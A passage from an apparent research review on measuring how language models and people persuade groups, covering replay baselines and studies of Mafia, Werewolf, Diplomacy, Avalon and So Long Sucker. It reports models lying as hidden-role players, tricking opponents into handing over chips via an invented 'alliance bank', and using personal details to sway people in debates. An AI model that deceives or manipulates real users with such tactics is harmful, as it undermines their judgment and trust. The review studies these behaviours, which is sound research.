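Rescaling and the tilt can also rank the same results differently. Suppose one group of voters is right 60% of the time in a game where chance is 40%, and another is right 35% of the time in a game where chance is 10%. Rescaling measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect voting a group has covered, so the first group ranks higher, with 0.33 against 0.28. The tilt uses log-odds, which measure how much a group has multiplied its odds of being right, compared with chance. On that scale the second group ranks higher, at 1.58 above chance against 0.81. A ranking of persuaders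 or voters across different games should hold on both scales before anyone relies on it.

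## What the vote would have been without persuasion

Votes in a group can differ from random voting even when nobody speaks. When He and colleagues replayed Survivor with no discussion, the votes were still more concentrated than under random voting. In silent games of Mafia, Huang and Xiao found that the mafia was often better at avoiding elimination than it would have been under random voting. A result above chance therefore doesn't show that anyone was persuasive.

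Voters often have a suspect in mind before the last speech begins. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) presents a version of the game Mafia for language models in which the living players privately answer questions after each public message. In one set of 30 games, 86% of the non-mafia players' votes (176 of 204) went to the suspect they had just ranked highest, compared with 23.5% for random voting. A speaker who names that suspect will therefore look persuasive even if the speech changed no votes.

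Models also change their answers when no one tries to persuade them. In the debates with GPT-4o, more than half of the answers that changed after models saw their peers' answers also changed when the models reconsidered alone. Some voters join the majority, whatever its reasons.

### Following the majority

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested how often models adopt a majority's answer when the majority offers no arguments. They gave 12 open models questions with a right answer and showed them seven other participants' answers, all the same wrong option. On average, the models switched to the majority's answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines, the figure was about 32%. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, switched in 40.8% of trials. Without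 it, the 13.3% average would be about 11%.

How often models conform also depends on who the others are. The researchers told models that they belonged to "Group Blue", a meaningless label, and then attributed the seven wrong answers to Blue or to Green. Models adopted the wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when it came from Blue and 4.2% when it came from Green. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of the six models tested tended to conform more when voting was public. A comparison with and without a persuader therefore has to keep the labels and the voting rules the same.

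Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, studied majorities in open discussion by comparing 500 group chats among people with chats among three models. Each group worked on a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The model groups followed majorities more often and settled on an answer earlier. Among people who started with the right answer, 19.6% ended with a wrong one. Across the eight line-ups of models, the figure ranged from 12.2% to 78.7%, and only one line-up did better than the people.

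No participant in these chats had instructions to mislead the others. When correct listeners give up their answers in a debate with an adversary, some of them might have done so without one. Tak and colleagues used small models partly because GPT-5 groups reached 98.3% accuracy on the puzzle, which left few errors to study. The highest figures therefore probably don't apply to stronger models.

The evidence from real juries is less direct. In *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017) had the final votes and deliberation times from trials in Oregon and California, but no record of who changed their mind. They simulated juries and looked for the rules that best reproduced the data. In their main model, one juror each minute may reconsider, and a juror who does so takes the majority's side with probability p and the minority's side with probability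 1 − p. Jurors grow more stubborn the longer they hold an opinion, and the jury is more likely to stop once it has enough agreement for a verdict.

Without any herding, p would be 0.5. In the civil trials, the best-fitting values were 0.96 and 0.98 for six-person juries and 0.75 to 0.87 for twelve-person juries. Removing either herding or stubbornness from the model made the fit clearly worse. The researchers suggest that jurors in a minority can resist the majority better in a larger jury, which would explain why larger juries more often fail to reach a verdict.

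These results support herding but don't prove it. Jurors in the same trial hear the same evidence, so they would tend to agree even if they never spoke to each other. Burghardt and colleagues compared their model with others in which jurors vote independently, but those models account only roughly for how the strength of the evidence varies between trials. One of them fitted a group of long California trials better than any model with herding. The researchers also acknowledge that most of the data differed significantly from their main model.

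### Matched conditions

To measure the persuasion effect, the conditions with and without persuasion have to match in everything else, including the players, their roles, the conversation so far and the voting rules. A jury can deliberate only once, but researchers can save a game between models and restart it from the same point many times. For N saved positions,

persuasion effect = (1/N) × sum over positions of (share of votes for the pushed option with persuasion − share without it)

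What this difference means depends on what takes the place of the persuasion. The main choices are below.

| Control | What the comparison measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | The combined effect of everybody's talk | Which speaker changed the votes |
| Private reasoning in place of discussion | The effect of hearing others, apart from extra thinking | Which speaker changed the votes |
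| A neutral speaker | The effect of one speaker's argument | Its effect if nobody else made the same case |
| The same speaker, assigned at random to push another option | Whether votes follow the speaker's direction | The vote if the speaker pushed nothing |
| A plain repeat | How much votes vary when nothing changes | Any persuasion, unless combined with another control |

For questions with a right answer, researchers can measure the effect of discussion without a replay by comparing the group's answer after discussion with a majority vote over the members' independent first answers. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses this comparison. Discussion can be more accurate than the vote when members who are right persuade a mistaken majority, but the gain is smaller when they keep their disagreement to themselves.

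Replacing a player's speech with a neutral speaker's removes the argument but keeps the conversation going. Removing the speech entirely would leave a silence, which may itself look suspicious in a game about hidden enemies. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a control of this kind in a two-player game. It replays a round with the partner's real message, with a fixed dummy message in the same format, and with no message. Comparing the real message with the dummy separates the effect of its content from the effect of receiving any message.

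Another kind of neutral speaker gives relevant information without choosing it for the listener. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the persuader reveals facts about competing proposals to a listener with set preferences. A persuader who draws six times at random from the nine available facts will persuade a perfectly rational listener about 7.5% of the time, so a persuader has to beat that rate to show skill in choosing facts. The researchers also recorded each human listener's choice before the first message and excluded listeners whose choice didn't fit their assigned preferences.

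Replacing one speaker can understate that speaker's influence when others make the same case. If two persuaders each make a case strong enough to decide the vote, replacing either one will appear to have no effect. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, replayed votes against innocent players in *Among Us* after deleting some of the information available to the voter. Where several items supported the same vote, the vote stayed the same 99% of the time after the most important item was deleted, but only 42% of the time after a selected group of items was deleted.

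Replaying a discussion unchanged shows how much of a change in votes is noise. In the politeness experiment in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, 16.0% of the other players' votes changed when the researchers replayed a day without rewording anything. When they made all of a speaker's rewordable messages polite, about one vote in seven changed, slightly fewer than in this control. Without the control, a reader might have attributed those changes to politeness.

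Noise always adds to a count of changed votes, because a change in any direction counts. In a difference between vote shares, random changes cancel out on average, though they make the estimate less precise. A study that counts changed votes therefore has to subtract the rate at which votes change when the vote is repeated without persuasion, while one that compares shares mainly needs enough replays for a precise estimate.

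### An example of random assignment

Choosing the persuader's target at random stops the persuader from picking someone the group already plans to remove. Experiments with people do this too. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) assigns human persuaders to support or oppose a proposition and pays them a dollar for every 20 percentage points they move the other person in the assigned direction, up to five dollars.

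In an invented example, a group has to vote out Ann, Ben or Cal, and the persuader is a fourth player whose vote doesn't count. The researchers restart the game 100 times from the same point. The persuader argues against Ann in 50 replays and against Ben in the other 50, in random order. The researchers also run another 50 replays in which the persuader only comments on the rules.

| Persuader's task | Votes for Ann | Votes for Ben | Votes for Cal |
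|---|---|---|---|
| Argue against Ann | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Argue against Ben | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Stay neutral | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The persuader is almost equally effective against Ann and Ben. Compared with votes when it stays neutral, it adds 10 points to Ann's share and 8 to Ben's. If the baseline were random voting, which would give each suspect 33%, its effect would appear to be 27 points against Ann and only 5 against Ben. Most of that difference comes from the group's existing suspicion of Ann, who gets half of the votes even when the persuader stays neutral.

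Comparing the two assigned directions gives a larger figure. Ann gets 16 points more when the persuader argues against her than when it argues against Ben. Compared with the neutral replays, she gains ten points in the first case and loses six in the second. The 16-point difference shows that votes follow the persuader, but it overstates how many votes the persuader adds compared with saying nothing, so the neutral replays are worth running too.

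Suppose the standard deviation of Ann's share across replays is 25 points. With 50 replays in each condition, the standard error of a difference between conditions is √(25²/50 + 25²/50) = 5 points. The 95% interval for the 16-point difference is then about 6 to 26 points, and the interval for the 10-point effect barely excludes zero.

Random assignment also removes the skill of choosing a target, which matters in a real game. A good persuader may win by finding the player whose position is weakest and concentrating on that player. Random assignment may also require a werewolf to argue against its own partner, which the model might do with less effort. To measure the value of choosing well, researchers could add a condition in which the persuader picks the target, then compare that target's votes with its votes in the neutral replays.

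### Werewolf and Survivor without discussion

He and colleagues replayed four games without their discussion phase, using the same models, seats, roles and starting deals. Each condition included 270 games of Werewolf, 270 of Resistance, 90 of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last. In Werewolf, they also ran a version in which each player wrote private reasoning instead of speaking. Models often reason in their speeches, so removing the speeches might make them vote worse by giving them less chance to think.

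| Measure | With discussion | Private reasoning | No discussion | Random voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf: villagers' votes for a wolf, excluding the seer | 53% | not reported | 40% | 41% |
| Werewolf: games won by the wolves | 56% | 69% | 73% | not reported |
| Werewolf: games won by GPT-5-mini's villagers | 96% | 22% | 30% | not reported |
| Survivor: ballots for the player who left | 78% | not run | 62% | 55% |
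| Dead Last: finals with an agreed split of the prize | 40% | not run | 2% | not reported |

In Werewolf, villagers other than the seer voted no better than chance without discussion. On the first day, they knew only who had died. The seer, who had inspected one player overnight, voted for a wolf 60% of the time but could not tell the others the result. Much of the benefit of discussion probably comes from the seer sharing this information, which takes some persuasion because the others have to believe it.

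Extra thinking explains little of the benefit. Discussion reduced the wolves' win rate by 17 points, while private reasoning alone reduced it by 4, a difference that could be chance with 270 games per condition. GPT-5-mini's villagers won less often with private reasoning than with neither reasoning nor discussion, although each model played the village in only about 27 games. Huang and Xiao also tried a private planning turn in Mafia, and it didn't improve the results of either group they tested. Both studies therefore indicate that the benefit comes from hearing from other players.

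As with the killers in *Hoodwinked*, the replays don't show how persuasive the wolves were, because the 13-point gain in the villagers' accuracy combines the effects of honest talk and the wolves' lies. Honest talk alone might have raised accuracy by 15 points or by 30. To find out, researchers would have to let the villagers talk normally and replace only the wolves' speeches with neutral ones.

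The winner of Survivor often changes even between two games with discussion, so He and colleagues compared ballots instead of winners. The silent groups were already 7 points above random voting, so anyone who compared the games with discussion only to chance would attribute 23 points to discussion instead of 16. Players in silent games can still react to earlier votes, and models may share habits, such as a preference for a certain position in the list of names.

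Discussion also accounted for most of the difference between models. The Werewolf ratings from He and colleagues spanned 725 points with discussion and 232 without it, although the models ranked in nearly the same order. Stronger models seem to gain more from discussion, but the ratings combine how well a model speaks with how well it listens.

### Speaking at once, in turn or not at all

Huang and Xiao compared three ways of running a day of Mafia: players wrote statements simultaneously, spoke one after another, or made no statements. Games in different conditions generally used the same role assignments. They compared the groups' tilt, which measures how much better or worse a group is than random elimination at removing mafia members.

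Simultaneous talk helped the citizens in all nine group compositions, which ranged from 8 to 46 players. It raised the tilt by 0.35 to 1.05 compared with silence. With 46 players and 5 mafia members, citizens won 70% of games with simultaneous talk and 29% in silence.

Chance is the wrong baseline here because the silent groups did worse than chance. With 16 players, 5 of them mafia, these groups had a tilt of −0.84, which would reduce the chance of removing a mafia member on the first day from 31% to about 16%. Citizens won only 2.8% of the silent games, whereas Migdał's formula gives them about 15% if every elimination is random. With simultaneous talk, they won 26%, which is about 23 percentage points more than in the silent games but only about 11 more than under random play.

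The mafia can beat chance without speaking by coordinating their votes, since everyone sees the full voting record, and by choosing who dies at night. In all nine silent compositions, citizens who had voted for a mafia member were more likely than others to die that night. Huang and Xiao didn't run experiments to measure how much each method contributes.

Turn-taking removed most of the benefit of talk. It allowed the same number of statements as simultaneous talk but did better than silence in only three of the nine compositions. Landslide votes hit the mafia at 1.08 times the chance rate under turn-taking, compared with 2.53 times under simultaneous talk. This gap explains about two fifths of the difference in accuracy between the two formats, and ordinary days explain the rest.

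Speaking order had effects that a reader of the transcripts could easily mistake for persuasion. When participants took turns, 49% of later statements named the day's first speaker, compared with 18% when everyone talked simultaneously. The group also eliminated the first speaker 1.66 times as often as it would have if position made no difference. Anyone who attacked the first speaker would therefore often have seemed persuasive, even though the speaking order was part of the reason for the vote.

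Repeating an accusation didn't mean voting on it either. When a day of turn-taking opened with an accusation, later statements named the target more often than under simultaneous talk (84% against 62%), but fewer ballots followed the accusation (34% against 43%). Judging persuasion by how often others echoed an accusation would therefore rank the two formats in the wrong order. The researchers didn't assign the accusations at random, so these figures are associations.

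The matching in this study was also incomplete. The players' strategy notes carried over from game to game, so groups that talked and groups that stayed silent developed different strategies. Comparing their later games therefore measures the effect of talk together with the effect of those different histories. The first games avoid this problem because nobody had notes yet. In 23 matched pairs of first games, simultaneous talk raised the tilt by 1.25 (95% interval 0.54 to 2.22), so the benefit didn't depend on the notes.

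Talking doesn't always help the majority. In games with 70 players, each of whom could read only 8 statements a day, talking groups found the mafia less often than silent ones. When players could read 12 statements a day, the difference was too uncertain to tell which groups did better. Each condition was tested on a single line of groups that shared notes, so part of the result may reflect those groups' habits.

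### Replaying a single speech

MafiaScope comes closer to measuring one speaker's influence. Karpov and colleagues saved a game just before a player spoke and voted, generated 500 possible speeches, and picked 19 that differed in wording and in whom the speaker voted for. They played the game to its end once with each speech and once with the original. They did this for 11 decisions from five games, which gave 220 continuations.

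In one game, the mafia won after a player called Dana made a speech. The villagers won instead with three of the 20 versions of the speech, but each version ran only once, so those wins may be due to chance. If the speech made no difference and the villagers had a 10% chance of winning each continuation, they would still win three or more out of 20 about a third of the time.

The choice of decisions also affects the results. Villagers won 17 of the 60 continuations from randomly chosen decisions, but only 9 of the 160 from decisions in which a non-mafia player was voting for an innocent. Many of those games were probably already going badly for the village, so one speech would have had little chance of changing the outcome. The speaker's own vote could also change with the speech, so even a real effect wouldn't necessarily come from persuading others. Karpov and colleagues say that estimating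 the effect of a speech requires repeated controls.

Answers to private questions are also noisy. When the researchers asked a model the same questions five times at each of nine saved points, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Most of the variation came during introductions and at night, when players have little information. A change in a model's answer after a speech may therefore be only noise, so researchers need repeated answers from both before and after the speech.

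Asking the private questions doesn't seem to change the games much. The mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them. The 95% interval for the difference in win rate runs from 15 percentage points lower with questions to 7 points higher, so a moderate effect remains possible.

A proper test of Dana's speech would replay the game many times with the original speech and many times with one alternative, keeping Dana's own vote fixed. If the alternative raised the villagers' chance of winning from 10% to 25%, researchers would need about 100 replays of each speech to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the other players' votes that day, instead of who wins, should take fewer replays because less of the game happens between the speech and the vote.

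## Groups in which people and models argue together

In most experiments on group votes, models have played both the persuader and the listeners. But people still cast most of the votes that matter outside the laboratory, and a speech that sways a model may not sway a person. Experiments that put people and models in the same group are fewer and smaller, and several measure something other than votes.

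### Planned and final moves in Diplomacy

The most direct comparison of human and model persuaders in a group comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers and compete for supply centres, the regions that count towards victory. Players negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, combines a language model with a planning system. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

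Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of that success came from talking. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the other seats. The players knew that some of their opponents were bots, but not which ones.

An order is not a vote, but the researchers' method avoids a problem that many vote counts have. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they were planning to make. Cicero writes its messages from a set of moves it has already chosen, so the researchers could log its plans too. A parser then turned the messages into the moves they proposed, and the researchers compared each proposal with the listener's plans and final orders:

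persuasion = 1 if a is in F and a is not in P, and 0 otherwise

Here a is the move that one player suggests to another, P is the set of moves the listener planned before they talked, and F is the set of moves the listener finally ordered. If Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany then orders the move to Sweden, England's suggestion scores 1. If Germany had already planned to move to Sweden, the suggestion would score 0, even though Germany did what England asked.

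Both people and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, with these results:

| Persuader | Listener | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. With persuasion attempts making up 8% of messages, people made roughly 180 attempts on each other and Cicero made about 560 on people. The difference in success rate is therefore probably not just chance, although attempts within a game are not independent. Cicero may still have changed more human moves in total (about 60, against just under 40), because it sent people three times as many messages as they sent each other.

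The measure has no baseline for how often players change their moves without persuasion, so a player who finds a better move alone during the ten minutes of negotiation counts as persuaded if somebody also suggested that move. In a check of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases the parser flagged as persuasion were correct, and it found 72% of the real cases. It looks back only one message, so it misses persuasion that takes a longer exchange.

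Distrust could explain part of Cicero's lower rate. Players became fairly good at identifying the bots. They judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. Players might therefore have rejected a good suggestion from a suspected bot that they would have accepted from a person. Separating distrust from weak arguments would have required varying who appeared to send the message.

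Cicero won 20 of the 24 games anyway. In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three could send messages. The most useful kind of messaging gained a player about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, and the 95% interval included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Cicero's wins therefore reflect its planning and are almost no evidence that it persuades well.

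When Cicero was the listener, people and Cicero were almost equally persuasive, with success rates of 8.6% and 7.0%. The ten-point difference appeared only when people were listening, so a test with only model listeners would have missed it.

Cicero is four years old, and newer models may do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied three more recent open models: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Magistral 24B. They took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from games between people and had each model reply to a player's last message. Another model checked every reply for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring the other player. The researchers then calculated each model's average rate of each tactic per sentence and compared these eight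 numbers with those for the people's messages.

Magistral's profile was the closest to the human one, and the R1-trained model's was the furthest from it. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Training them on 18,420 messages from rounds in which the human player later gained supply centres narrowed the gap.

In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, and a player in a promising position may have more to write about. More importantly, nobody had to act on the models' replies, so the study shows that newer models can be trained to negotiate in a more human style, but not whether they would persuade people more often than Cicero did.

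### People in Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon

Hidden-role games with human players end in votes, but researchers have mostly reported which side won. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) added one model to each of 21 games of Mafia among people. The games had 7 to 12 players, who typed into a group chat whenever they liked, so the agent, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, had to decide when to write as well as what to write. The researchers prompted it to write more often when it had sent less than its share of the messages and less often when it had sent more.

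The agent won about as often as the people did, both as mafia and as an ordinary citizen. Team wins are weak evidence of persuasion, and if roles were assigned at random, the agent would have been in the mafia in only five or six of the games.

After each game, 59.6% of the people correctly identified the agent. A random guess among the other players would be right only about 15% of the time, so most players had evidently noticed something. The agent's messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless present the 59.6% as a sign that people struggle to detect the agent.

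Players who sent the most messages were also voted out most often, but they may have written more because others had already accused them, as with the persuasive phrases in *Among Them*.

An older study, *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), compared a trained agent with a person in the same seat in seven-player Werewolf, with 160 human participants. When the other six players were copies of the agent, the agent won more often than a person did. When the other six were people, the agent lost this advantage and won about as often as a person did. Its skill still carried over fairly well, given that it had never trained with people.

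He, Huang and colleagues reversed the arrangement by putting one person among seven models. When the person was a werewolf, the werewolves won 8 of 10 games, compared with 9 of 20 in the matching games with only models. When the person was on the villagers' side, the werewolves won 3 of 10, compared with 2 of 20. The werewolves won more often with a person in the game, on either side.

People might be good at deceiving models and bad at spotting models that deceive, but ten games are too few to establish either. The 95% interval for the win rate is 49% to 94% for the human werewolves and 26% to 66% for the model werewolves. The human werewolf also had a model as a partner, and the pair killed a player each night, so what the person said may have had little to do with some of the wins. The researchers also selected the 12 players from 20 volunteers, partly by their scores on the persuasiveness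 questionnaire.

A Princeton thesis, *Secret Robot* (2026), suggests that models are less effective at deceiving people. It used Avalon, a game in which players vote on who goes on a series of quests and a secret Evil team tries to make the quests fail. The study randomly assigned games to three conditions that differed in how many AI agents were on the Evil team. Evil teams with agents did far worse than all-human ones, and teams that paired a person with an agent did especially badly.

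The mixed pairs' poor results suggest that weak persuasion was not the only problem. If it were, replacing one agent with a person should have helped. The person and the agent may have failed to coordinate, for example by telling stories that didn't fit together. A model can therefore hurt its side's chances in a vote without being a worse speaker than the person it replaces.

The thesis's results match those of the earlier Avalon experiments, in which language-model agents had limited success on the Evil team. The Mafia result looks more favourable, but the agent played most of its games as an honest citizen. Among these studies, models failed most clearly in games where they had to deceive people as part of a team.

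### When another agent gives in

The behavior of other listeners in a group may also help a persuader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested this by having one AI agent try to persuade a person and a second agent at the same time. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and assigned 120 to each of four conditions. The topic was healthy eating, and GPT-4.1 wrote both agents' messages.

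The persuader argued for five turns. The control group talked only to the persuader, while the other three groups also talked with a second agent. In two of these groups, the second agent was sceptical at first and then agreed in the third turn. In the other, it remained unconvinced. People in the group with the unconvinced agent, and in one of the two groups where the agent agreed, had first chatted with it about everyday habits such as exercise or sleep.

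Participants rated their eating habits from 1 to 5 beforehand, and afterwards rated how they would like to eat in future. The change in wording probably raised the scores in every condition, so only the differences between conditions are informative. Sasaki and Inaba's figures imply these differences from the control group:

| Second agent | Attitude change compared with no second agent | Statistically significant |
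|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, after a friendly chat | +0.27 | No |
| Persuaded, no chat | −0.16 | No |
| Never persuaded, after a friendly chat | −0.36 | Yes |

The largest reported effect, 0.625 points, is the difference between the first and last rows. More than half of it comes from the harm done by the unconvinced agent. There is no clear evidence that adding an agent that gives in works better than having the persuader talk to the person alone.

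Participants also reread the conversation afterwards and rated how far they had accepted the argument at each point. Their acceptance rose sharply in the turn when the second agent agreed. But in the first two turns, while that agent was still raising doubts, they had accepted the argument less than the control group had. Some of the rise may therefore have been a recovery from doubts the agent had encouraged.

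These results suggest that an AI listener's reaction affects what people say they intend to do. But an agent that visibly refuses to be persuaded may help the persuader's opponents more than an agent that is persuaded helps the persuader. The participants didn't vote, and nobody checked whether they changed what they ate.

Several agents on the same side can also make people feel pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people talked with one, three or five agents. Those with five reported more pressure to fit in than those with one, in all four conditions of the experiment. When asked an open question about their experience, 3% of people with one agent (one person) mentioned feeling pressure, compared with 12% of those with three (four people) and 20% of those with five (six people). These numbers are small, and people can feel pressure without giving in to it.

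### Agreeing on a description

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how many members of a group were models. Groups of 24 played a description game for 40 rounds. In each round, players were paired at random, and both wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people earned money for similar descriptions, so everyone had a reason to settle on a common wording, but no one was told to promote a particular description.

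The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between the players' final descriptions, where 1 would mean that every description was identical in meaning.

| AI agents among the 24 players | Consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4.3% |

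A few agents appeared to help the group agree, but agreement appeared to suffer when a third or half of the players were agents. Agreement recovered when 75% were agents, but this result is less informative about people. With 18 agents, 153 of the 276 possible pairs of players are two agents and only 15 are two people, so the average can be high mainly because the agents agree with each other.

In the group with 8 agents, Chen and colleagues report that the agents contributed 60.7% of the final words. This isn't a simple share of the words, because the researchers adjusted it for the number of agents and people. They took each word that appeared in all of the last five rounds and counted who had used it in the three rounds after it first appeared. The score for a word is

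s = (A/p) / (A/p + H/(1 − p))

where A and H are the numbers of early uses by agents and people, and p is the agents' share of the group. A score of 50% means that agents and people used the word equally often per head. With p at one third, a word with 44 early uses by agents and 56 by people would score 61%. The agents therefore had more influence on the vocabulary than their numbers would suggest, but people could still have supplied most of the early uses.

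The same calculation for the ideas behind the words, such as whether the shape looks like a rabbit or a set of triangles, gives the agents about 36%, which is less than their share of the group's members. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, the agents' influence on ideas grew relative to their influence on words, but consensus fell by another 9.6%. A minority that keeps its own wording may therefore influence a group's language while making agreement harder.

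This experiment measures influence on shared language, not on votes. Players could adopt another player's phrase to earn a higher score without changing their minds. After the game, people in the groups with more agents agreed less with the final description, even where the group had converged strongly. They were also about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description when they believed an AI had written it, but more willing when it resembled what the rest of the group was writing. Chen and colleagues suggest that conformity may explain the agents' influence better than persuasion.

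The exact percentages at which the effect changes direction aren't reliable thresholds, because each row of the table comes from one group. Despite the very small reported p-values, a different group of 8 agents might have settled on a common wording by luck. Replacing the agents with a smaller model from the same family also raised consensus in the 8-agent group from 0.534 to 0.725. That increase could come from the model, the particular group, or both.

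### Replaying human discussions with models

Experiments with models alone could stand in for mixed groups if model groups discussed and voted like human ones. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested whether they do, using 100 human group chats about the Wason card puzzle, which Tak and colleagues also used. Shao created an agent for each person in a chat, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion, and had the agents hold their own discussion. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

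The agents agreed far more often than the people had. Of the 45 human groups where everyone spoke, 51.1% ended with all members giving the same answer. The matching agent groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The 95% intervals for the differences from the human groups are 19 to 49 percentage points for chat mode and 30 to 59 for reasoning mode.

The restriction to groups where everyone spoke matters because about one in five people in the full set never posted a message, while almost every agent did. Across all 100 human groups, the rate of full agreement ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how the silent members' answers are counted. In a real vote, a silent member's ballot counts as much as anyone else's, but a persuader can't answer objections that the member never raises. This problem hardly arises in the simulated discussions.

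Shao also had the agents work without seeing each other's messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement depended on the discussion. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, because the agents mostly solved the familiar puzzle on their own. Agreement alone doesn't show that the agents persuaded each other.

Agreement doesn't show that the groups were right. Shao replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but kept the same logical structure. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 12% when the puzzle used letters and numbers.

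A researcher who used these agents to predict a human vote would overestimate unanimity and underestimate how many dissenters hold out. A persuader who won over a majority might appear to win over everyone. But the error may go the other way on questions of opinion. When Shao replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents held on to their starting views more than the students had. The test covered only five groups and 20 students, so it doesn't establish how large a correction should be, but it is a reason for caution about applying the same one to every topic.

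### Which results carry over

The largest gap between a model's results against other models and against people comes from *So Long Sucker*, a 1950 board game in which players need allies but eventually have to betray them. The project website *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports results from early 2026. Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest games against other models, in which it persuaded opponents to hand over chips for safekeeping in an invented "alliance bank". It won 3.7% of public games with one person and three models. The people won 88.4% of 605 games, compared with the 25% expected if all players had an equal chance.

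The drop is too large to attribute to failed persuasion alone. The models shared the remaining 11.6% of wins, an average of about 3.9% for each model in a game, so Gemini lost its lead over the others. Models directed 86% of their attacks at other models, compared with the 67% expected if they chose at random among three surviving opponents, so they were weakening each other more than the person. Only about one in ten of the public sessions reached the end, and the players who stayed may have been unusually good. According to the site, people rarely quit after being eliminated, but they could also have quit earlier, when they were losing.

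Even so, rankings of persuaders based on their success with other models shouldn't be applied to people without a test on people. Qwen3 32B won none of the longest games against models but had the best record with people, at 9.4%. Together with Cicero's results, this suggests that both the size of a persuader's effect and its rank can change with the audience.

The tendency to follow others' opinions carries over better from models to people, though its strength does not. People also respond to agents that agree or hold out, and they adopt wording that is common in their group. But they resist wording they attribute to an AI, and human groups can keep disagreeing where groups of models would come to agree. The large shifts in debates between models, such as GPT-3.5 listeners adopting an adversary's wrong answer, are therefore evidence only about models. To show that such shifts occur in people,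 researchers would need to compare a model given a randomly assigned answer with a neutral control in groups of human voters.

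## How models compare with human persuaders

In Diplomacy, people persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. In one-to-one conversations, newer models have been more persuasive than people. Researchers have also run much larger comparisons there than in groups. The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. People paid a flat fee may not try very hard, while champion debaters competing for a cash prize are skilled and motivated.

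### Lay people on a flat fee

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another participant. Each debate took about ten minutes and covered a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random. In some conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. They earned about three dollars whether or not they persuaded anyone.

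When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant ended closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people (95% interval 26% to 161%). The researchers also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties, which is the same odds ratio converted to a probability, 1.812/(1 + 1.812). Without the personal details, the odds were 22% higher, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 may have been no more persuasive than the people.

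The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference has a p-value of 0.07. GPT-4 was still more persuasive than people after the correction, but it's no longer clear how much of its lead comes from personalisation.

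In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because defending a position for ten minutes made them more convinced of it. GPT-4 and the human opponents both faced this obstacle, so the comparison is fair, but being more persuasive here partly meant keeping participants from moving further towards their assigned side.

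### Persuaders with a bonus at stake

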